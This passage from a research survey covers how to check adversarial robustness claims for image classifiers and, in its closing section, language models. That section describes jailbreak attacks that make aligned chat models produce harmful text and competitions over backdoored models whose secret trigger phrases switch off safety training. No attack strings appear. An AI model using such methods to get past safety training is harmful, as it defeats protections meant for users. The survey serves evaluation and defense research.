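The simplest choices of g pointed from the current image toward another image, such as the average member of the class. A more principled choice came from a diffusion model. It subtracted the direction that makes a noisy image more realistic in general from the direction that makes it a more realistic member of the class. Ganz and colleagues first checked by eye that large attacks produced features of the target class, then measured robustness with AutoAttack. These are their results for one CIFAR-10 architecture:

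| Training method | Unaltered images | Euclidean limit 0.5 | ℓ∞ limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients toward the nearest image of each class | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Gradients toward the average of each class | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients toward one fixed image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
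| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Increasing λ made the gradients more interpretable and the networks more robust. Adding the penalty to TRADES raised its accuracy at 8/255 from 43.54% to 45.78%. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion-based method had 43.53% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training.

This is the strongest evidence that interpretable gradients and robustness are linked in both directions. But it shows only that one way of producing such gradients also adds robustness, not that every model with them is robust. Robustness also varied widely among the four networks trained for interpretable gradients, from 7.51% to 23.97% accuracy at 8/255. A tester who saw that a network's gradients were interpretable would have had little idea of its true robust accuracy. All of these figures are upper bounds from AutoAttack.

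*DeepDefense* (2025) trains each layer's gradient to align with that layer's features rather than with human perception. If the gradient is parallel to the input, a small change perpendicular to the input has no first-order effect on the loss. The paper takes this to imply robustness to such changes. But the argument covers only the slope of the loss at the original input, and the loss may curve upward farther away. An attacker can also make changes that are not perpendicular to the input.

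### Changing the gradients without changing the answers

A mathematical result shows how weak the link can be. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites work by Srinivas and Fleuret, who showed that someone can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function h(x) to every class score. The model turns its scores z into probabilities with the softmax formula, in which the addition cancels out:

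exp(zᵢ + h) / Σ exp(zⱼ + h) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The model gives the same probabilities for every input, so its robustness is unchanged. But the gradient of each score now includes the gradient of h, which could look like almost anything. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* suggests that robust classifiers resist such manipulation, because adversarial training relies on the gradients. That reasoning doesn't apply to this manipulation, because the loss under attack depends only on the probabilities.

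A tester can avoid the problem by examining the gradient of the loss, or of the difference between two scores, because h cancels out in both. The choice of gradient also affects the results for ordinary models. Kaur and colleagues got more convincing images by raising the target class's raw score than by lowering the cross-entropy loss.

### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made interpretability central to their case for a new defense. They proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look interpretable to people. They reported that the defense, without adversarial training, reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-100 figure was about five points above the best model on RobustBench.

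The defense has three components:

- **Several resolutions.** The model receives four copies of each image at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, scaled back to the same size. It adds random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast, loosely imitating the way human eyes move.
- **Predictions from inside the network.** Small classifiers read the features at many layers and each predicts a class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the last layer often leaves the predictions of earlier layers intact.
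- **CrossMax.** This rule combines the layers' predictions in a way that stops one overconfident layer from deciding the result.

Suppose three layers score "cat" and "dog" as (5, 3), (4, 1) and (0, 20), where an attack has fooled only the third layer. Averaging the scores gives 3 for "cat" and 8 for "dog", which is the wrong answer. CrossMax instead starts by subtracting each layer's highest score, which gives (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest value for each class, which is 0 for both. Finally, it takes a middle-ranking value for each class. Here that is the second-highest, which is 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so the answer is "cat". The released code uses the third-highest value across more layers.

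This rule also makes the model harder to attack with gradients. The layer supplying the chosen value can change from one attack step to the next, so raising a score in one layer may make CrossMax use a value from another. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this to hinder attackers. They tried variants of the rule and concluded that the rule was very unlikely to be masking gradients by accident.

With changes of up to 128/255, an attack turned a pear into two apples and a white cloud into the snow on a mountain. Starting from a plain grey image, it produced recognizable images of CIFAR-100 classes. The same procedure produced noise on an ordinary network and only suggestive patterns on the leading adversarially trained model.

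Another experiment in the paper casts doubt on whether robustness explains these images. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked CLIP, an ordinary model that matches images with text, using "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed" as the target. A standard attack produced noise. Adding random noise during the attack brought out a trace of structure, and adding random shifts produced recognizable buildings. When they also combined changes at many resolutions, the whole image became interpretable. They got similar results with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. None of these models had a defense, so the interpretability came from how they ran the attack. The paper's defense uses similar techniques, so it could produce interpretable images for the same reason without being very robust.

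### How the defense lost most of its accuracy

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained the defense with its designers' code and reproduced most of its reported robustness. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. The 72% came from an ensemble of three, a larger model that had not been released.

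They then plotted the loss around an image and found that the surface was full of spikes, so plain PGD had little chance of succeeding. With the randomness switched off, the surface was much smoother but still had a significant local minimum. When they averaged over many random draws, the overall slope was steadier, but small spikes remained. This may explain how large attacks could produce meaningful images while small ones failed. In a separate test with planted adversarial examples, the original attack passed only 60% of the time, although a successful attack was always possible.

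The team improved the attack in stages, and each indented row below adds to the one above it. All figures are for 100 test images at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| – transfer from a model without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| – gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
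| – more averaging, tuned steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Auto-PGD with transfer and averaging | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| – larger limit early in the search | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| – 1,000 steps in total | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Best result of either attack for each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

In the transfer stage, the attackers replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that easier model, and tested the resulting images on the real defense. This worked better than attacking the defense directly, which shows that CrossMax had been masking gradients. They also let Auto-PGD search up to three times the allowed distance of 8/255 in its early steps, then returned to 8/255 for the final steps.

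With 100 images, a measured accuracy of 10.9% has a 95% sampling interval of roughly 6% to 19%, which is far too narrow to explain a drop of 51 points. The published ± values, between 1.3 and 4.0 points, come from repeating each test ten times, which does not remove this sampling error. Combining the two attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100 compared with the stronger attack alone. This suggests that similar attacks would not find much more, but both used the same substitute for CrossMax and so could miss the same adversarial examples.

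The case also shows that more recognizable images do not always mean more robustness. The leading adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model kept 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three times what the defense kept under the final attack, but its images were less recognizable. Zhang and colleagues also found that some of the changes made by their own successful attacks at 8/255 were interpretable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, while others did not seem to be.

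### The error in the first attack

The first report on this defense, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr (22 November 2024), found near-zero accuracy under attack and concluded that the defense was not robust. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded its own perturbation limit.

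The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. It limited each round's change to 8/255, measured from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort reproduced the attack and found total changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds, the total could reach 160/255, which is more than enough to turn any photograph plain grey. The near-zero result was therefore not a valid upper bound on robust accuracy at 8/255.

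Fort found the error within three weeks of the report's release, and the authors promptly acknowledged it. The corrected report of February 2025 includes results from a second team that had independently tested the defense. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images to disk and use a separate program to check them against the original images and the defense.

Fort still supports the defense in the note. Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defense under a correctly limited attack. This doesn't contradict the 13.6% figure, because both the model and the attack were different.

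Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures. A lecture audience, shown two attacked images and a short list of possible classes, mostly agreed with the model that a house was a road and a sea was a mountain. If changes of 8/255 can alter what an image shows, measured robust accuracy can understate how often the model is right. But two small images with a restricted choice of answers are very weak evidence that this happens often, and they cannot explain a drop of 51 points.

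### ME-Net as an earlier case

*ME-Net* also appealed to human vision, arguing that people recognize objects by their global structure, while adversarial changes are more local. Deleting random pixels should therefore destroy the attack, and reconstructing the image should restore the object's structure. In the paper's tests, the defense without adversarial training kept 91.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a PGD transfer attack, compared with 64.2% for an adversarially trained network.

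Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the designers' result of 35% accuracy in white-box tests of a version without adversarial training. The averaging that had worked on the adversarially trained version lowered this to 15%. They then removed the deletion and reconstruction steps and attacked the classifier alone. Its gradients were highly interpretable, even though it had trained only on images with deleted and reconstructed pixels. The attack could not lower the classifier's accuracy below 10%, while an ordinary network's would normally fall to 0%.

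ME-Net and "Ensemble everything everywhere" therefore both had interpretable gradients and a little robustness. The gradients may have reflected a real difference from ordinary models, but they did not show that most of the claimed robustness was false.

### What missing interpretable gradients would show

If robust models usually have interpretable gradients, then a lack of them is a reason to distrust a supposedly robust model's measured accuracy. The gradients may look like noise because the model relies on fragile patterns, or because something is masking them.

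A robust model can also lack interpretable gradients. The most heavily regularized networks in the experiments by Srinivas and colleagues lacked them because the networks had become insensitive to almost any change in the input. In the extreme case, a model that always outputs "cat" has a gradient of zero everywhere, and no attack can change its output. But such models are inaccurate, so this explanation does not apply to a defense that classifies 90% of unaltered images correctly. Even an accurate, robust model's gradients may not form a clear picture when a class depends on the whole scene or when the inputs are not images.

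The absence of interpretable gradients is therefore stronger evidence against a robustness figure than their presence is for it, at least for accurate image classifiers. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of defenses with accurate robustness figures have interpretable gradients, and that 60% of those with badly overstated figures do. Finding interpretable gradients would then multiply the odds that a figure is accurate by only about 1.6, while finding none would divide them by 8. Nobody has measured these rates, and designers who know that reviewers like interpretable gradients may build defenses that produce them, which would make their presence even less informative.

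## Testing the attack on adversarial examples known to exist

Interpretable gradients, a simple design and stable results are indirect evidence that an attack was strong. A tester can also check the attack directly by running it on a model that is certain to have adversarial examples. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes altering a defended model so that every test image has at least one adversarial example within the limit, then running the attack that the defense's designers used. If the attack often finds none, it is too weak to support a claim that the original model is robust.

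They compare this to checking a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a wrong line, without disproving the theorem. Similarly, a tester can discredit an evaluation without finding an adversarial example for the original defense. Unlike the indicators of attack failure, which mostly detect problems during a gradient attack, this test works with any kind of attack.

### The binarization test

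Most classifiers consist of feature layers, which turn an image into a list of numbers, and a final output layer, which turns those numbers into class scores. The test keeps the feature layers, along with any gradient masking in them, and replaces the output layer with a new one that has only two classes. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. The tester draws 999 random points from inside the allowed region, at most 95% of the way to its edge. The tester also draws one point from a corner of the region, where every colour value has changed by the full limit.
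2. The tester runs these points and the original image through the feature layers and records the features.
3. The tester trains the new output layer to separate the corner point from the other 1,000 points. If it classifies all of them correctly, the corner point is an adversarial example, because it lies within the limit and gets a different answer from the original image. Otherwise the tester skips the image.
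4. The tester runs the original attack on the new model. Any point in the region that the model assigns to the "corner" class counts as a success.
5. For comparison, the tester tries 400 random points, half of them from inside the region and half from its corners.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and required a score of at least 0.95. They also rescaled the new output layer to match the range of the original model's outputs, because some attacks fail when outputs are very large or very small.

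The task is easy for an attack with useful gradients. If the features were a linear function of the pixels, a single gradient step of size ε would always succeed, while random search almost never would. So when a gradient attack fails, either the feature layers are hindering the search or the attack contains a mistake.

Some defenses need their own version of the test. The error-correcting defense combines several output layers, so Zimmermann and colleagues trained several two-class layers for it. They expect the test to be difficult or impossible to adapt to some other designs, such as classifiers based on generative models. The new output layer also has to reproduce the original's unusual features. For a dummy-class defense, an ordinary two-class layer would remove the dummy outputs that misdirected AutoAttack, so AutoAttack might pass the test.

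### Defenses with detectors

If a defense includes a detector that rejects suspicious images, an attack has to produce a wrong answer that the detector accepts. The tester leaves the detector unchanged and redraws the corner point until the detector accepts it, which guarantees that a solution exists. Some attacks imitate the features of an accepted image from another class. For these, the tester adds accepted points from outside the region, at 1.75 times the limit, and trains the output layer to give them the same class as the corner point.

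An attack that ignores the detector can still pass this test if the detector accepts almost everything. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, in which the detector rejects the planted point and the attack must find a misclassified point that the detector also rejects. An attack has to pass both tests, so its overall score is the lower of its two scores.

### Setting the difficulty

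The tester can make the planted example easier or harder to find. Adding inner points makes the test harder because the new output layer assigns more of the region to the "inner" class, while adding corner points makes it easier because each one is another adversarial example for the attack to find. The tester can also move the decision boundary closer to the planted point, which leaves a smaller area of adversarial examples around it.

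The position of the boundary affected test results for a defense that trains a network to keep the features of different classes apart. The designers' PGD attack had left 32.32% accuracy, Auto-PGD 8.16%, and FAB 0.71%. As the boundary moved toward the planted point, PGD, Auto-PGD and random search succeeded less often, but FAB still succeeded on every image.

Every attack passes a test that is too easy, and even an attack that works well on the original defense may fail one that is too hard. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and making the test easier until the attack succeeds on nearly every image. If no setting achieves this, the attack fails the test. Its success also doesn't count if random search does about as well.

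The designers of a defense can keep making this test easier until their attack passes, so a high score means little unless they also report how often random search succeeded at the same setting.

### Results on thirteen flawed evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, all much less robust than their designers had reported. Other researchers had already broken eleven of them, and the team broke the other two. The original attacks scored below 0.95 on eleven of the thirteen.

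The best evidence for the test is that it raised doubts about two of the defenses before anyone had broken them. One was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, where the original attack scored only 0.04 on the test. The team then found that the evaluation code had not frozen the network's batch normalization layers, which rescale features using stored averages, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. Freezing these layers and increasing the attack from 20 to 75 PGD steps raised the score to 1.0, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

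The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. The team wrote a new attack that fooled the classifier while imitating the features of an ordinary image. It scored 0.99 and lowered the defense's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%. In a later test of this kind, the original attack on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense succeeded only 60% of the time, which was a similar warning sign.

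Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One was for an ensemble of networks that compute with different numerical precision. Its attack pushed each image away from the class the model predicted, rather than away from the true class. If the model was already wrong, the attack could move the image into the correct class and make the defense look better. The test could not reveal this error because its two-class model always classifies the original image correctly.

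The other was for feature scattering. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images, even after the team raised the number of inner points to 9,999, so the test was too easy to be informative. A tester who followed the advice about random search would have called this result inconclusive.

Four of the thirteen improved attacks also failed, although each had lowered its defense's accuracy by at least 12 points. Two were standard parts of AutoAttack that nobody had adapted to the defense. One of these was presumably Auto-PGD on the defense that separates features, where FAB did better. The third was Tramèr and colleagues' attack on mixup inference, which they thought could be improved, and the fourth was an attack on a defense that plants decoy weaknesses to trap attackers. These failures give reason to suspect that the lower accuracy figures are still too high, but the test may also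 have been harder than the original problem.

### What a pass is worth

The study tested two attacks on each defense, with these results:

| Attack | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from a flawed evaluation | 2 | 11 |
| Improved | 9 | 4 |

Suppose a reader gives a new evaluation a 10% chance of being sound, meaning that its attack is about as good as the improved ones. The odds are then 1 to 9. A pass multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of improved attacks divided by that of flawed ones:

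likelihood ratio = (9/13) / (2/13) = 4.5

The new odds are 4.5 to 9, so the probability rises from 10% to about 33%. A reader who started at 50% would end at about 82%. A fail multiplies the odds by (4/13) / (11/13), or about 0.36, which lowers a 10% probability to about 4%.

The ratio is very uncertain because it comes from only 26 results. If they are treated as independent, the 95% interval is roughly 1.2 to 17, so a pass could raise a 10% probability to between 12% and 65%. The thirteen defenses are also not a random sample. Their original evaluations all had large errors, and an attack that overstates robust accuracy by three points would probably pass more often than the original attacks did.

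The improved attacks are not a perfect standard either. If the four that failed the test really were too weak, it would be fairer to count them as flawed. Flawed attacks would then have passed 2 times out of 17 and sound ones 9 times out of 9, for a ratio of 8.5. That ratio is too high, because the test's own results were used to decide which attacks were sound.

Even a correct likelihood ratio would apply only to large errors. An improved attack counts as sound here because it did much better than the original, but its result may still be more than two points from the true robust accuracy. A score of 0.95 would mean that the attack finds 95% of the adversarial examples in the original model only if those examples were as easy to find as the planted ones.

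### Planted examples that attacks miss

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed that planted examples can be far harder to find. They trained 26 small networks on random data to give a wrong answer, by a tiny margin, at a chosen point near the edge of each region, but to withstand PGD everywhere else. They kept only the 206 planted examples that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts could find.

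These examples occupy very little space. In one network with 25 inputs and a limit of 0.5, they were on average about 0.00026 away from a point the network classified correctly. A box extending that far in every direction would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the allowed region.

An attack could pass the binarization test and still miss examples like these. But Zhou and colleagues had to train the networks specifically to hide them, and use special techniques to make the training work. The benchmark is therefore evidence that such examples can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Adding these examples to a test of attacks would not help much, because every standard attack would fail and the tester could not tell the good ones from the bad.

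The benchmark is mainly for checking verifiers, since a verifier that certifies any of these cases must be wrong. It exposed errors in three verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, whose developers have since fixed the problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists a version of it among that year's benchmarks.

### Searching part of the region exhaustively

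A tester can check an attack without altering the model by first finding some of the model's adversarial examples through brute force. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) describes a method that picks one to six directions in image space and tries points on a regular grid along them. With six directions and nine values for each, the grid has up to 531,441 points. The tester then runs PGD in the same small space to see whether it finds adversarial examples for the same images.

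The paper tested this on an undefended network and on one defended with k-winners-take-all, an unusual activation function that Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated. On the undefended network, PGD with 20 restarts found an adversarial example for every image where any of the methods found one. On the defended network, it did so for 96% of such images when the search used one direction, but only 83% when it used six. The grid search with six directions succeeded on all of them.

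These examples belong to the model under test, so the tester does not have to assume that planted examples resemble real ones. But six directions are a tiny part of a space with 3,072. PGD did worse as the number of directions grew, so its miss rate in the full space could be much higher. The method also requires a model that has no randomness or whose randomness can be fixed.

### Mislabeled training images as canaries

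In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) changed the labels of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the training set. They chose images that an earlier model seemed closest to misclassifying under attack and gave each one the label of its most likely wrong class. They then adversarially trained a new network on the altered data.

The network learned the wrong label for 337 of these canaries (67.40%). The audit ran 20 PGD steps on each, with a limit of 8/255, to make the network return to the original label, and succeeded for 91.10% of them. By comparison, an ordinary attack on test images that the network classified correctly succeeded 36.82% of the time.

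The difference does not mean that the ordinary attack missed adversarial examples. It may be impossible to return a canary to its original label within the limit, so a failed attempt would not show that PGD was weak. The two rates also measure different tasks, because an ordinary attack pushes the network away from a correct answer, while the audit pushes it back toward one. The audit's task is probably easier because the network was trained on thousands of correctly labeled images of the same class.

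A control experiment supports this explanation. When Jung and Szyller chose both the images and the wrong labels at random, the network learned only 15 of the wrong labels (3%), but PGD still restored 80% of those. The high rate may therefore come more from the mislabeling than from the choice of images, though 15 images are too few to be sure.

Comparisons between defenses need similar care. With TRADES, PGD restored only 64.29% of the canaries whose wrong labels the network had learned, but the network had learned the wrong labels of 98% of the 500 canaries. PGD restored about 63% of all the canaries with TRADES and about 61% with ordinary adversarial training.

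The audit can reveal inputs on which a defense is unusually weak. For example, many canaries returned to their original label after changes of 4/255 or less. But the audit does not show how close a measured robust accuracy is to the true one.

### Known-answer tests for language models

Gradient attacks are harder to run on text than on images, because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid harmful replies. Two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA, made it produce toxic text in at most 8% of cases, even with a limit of 30 added tokens (words or pieces of words). The low success rate could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak.

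To find out which, they used brute force to build problems with known solutions. They took passages from Wikipedia, placed up to a million different token sequences in front of each one, and recorded how an older model, GPT-2, continued the text. For example, the next word after "Barack" is almost always "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model will probably produce a closing bracket. An attack is given "Barack" and has to find text to put before it that makes the model produce the bracket. They chose outputs that only about one sequence in a million produced.

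ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA solved 3.1%. When allowed ten times as many tokens as the known solution, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. GPT-2 is also easier to attack than a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the failed attacks on Vicuna did not prove that it was robust, and conjectured that better attacks would succeed.

A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) reported successful automated attacks on several such chat models, though they rarely worked on Claude 2. Before this stronger attack appeared, the known-answer test had already correctly indicated that the earlier attacks were too weak.

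A competition held the same year shows why a tester should count any successful input, including ones that nobody planted. The organizers trained language models to produce certain target texts in response to secret trigger phrases, with 1,000 triggers in each model. Teams received the target texts and had to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team scored 0.987 out of 1 for making the model produce the targets, but only 0.167 for matching the planted triggers, which is about what random sentences would have scored.

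The winners had found other phrases that worked, so a tester who counted only the planted triggers as successes would have judged a very effective attack a failure. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar results as a reason to doubt that current methods can reliably find hidden triggers. That matters to an auditor checking whether someone has tampered with a model, but less to a tester who only needs to know whether an attack can force a given output.

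The competition also showed how much an attack's implementation matters. The winning team used a method called GCG, but a standard version of GCG scored only 0.068 at producing the targets. A tester who ran only the standard version might have concluded that the targets were nearly impossible to produce.

A 2024 contest instead used planted triggers to measure how far each attack fell short. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five chat models, each with a secret phrase that switched off its safety training. Teams looked for phrases that made the models' answers as harmful as possible, and a separate model scored the answers, giving more harmful ones lower scores. The total score across the five models was 12.0 with no phrase and −37.7 with the planted phrases.

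The best of twelve teams reached −33.4, and the team in sixth place reached −17.4. On one model, the winning team's phrase worked better than the planted one and shared no tokens with it, so the planted phrases did not always produce the worst possible behaviour. But comparison with the planted phrases showed that most teams had missed behaviour much more harmful than what they found, which they could not have learned from their own scores.
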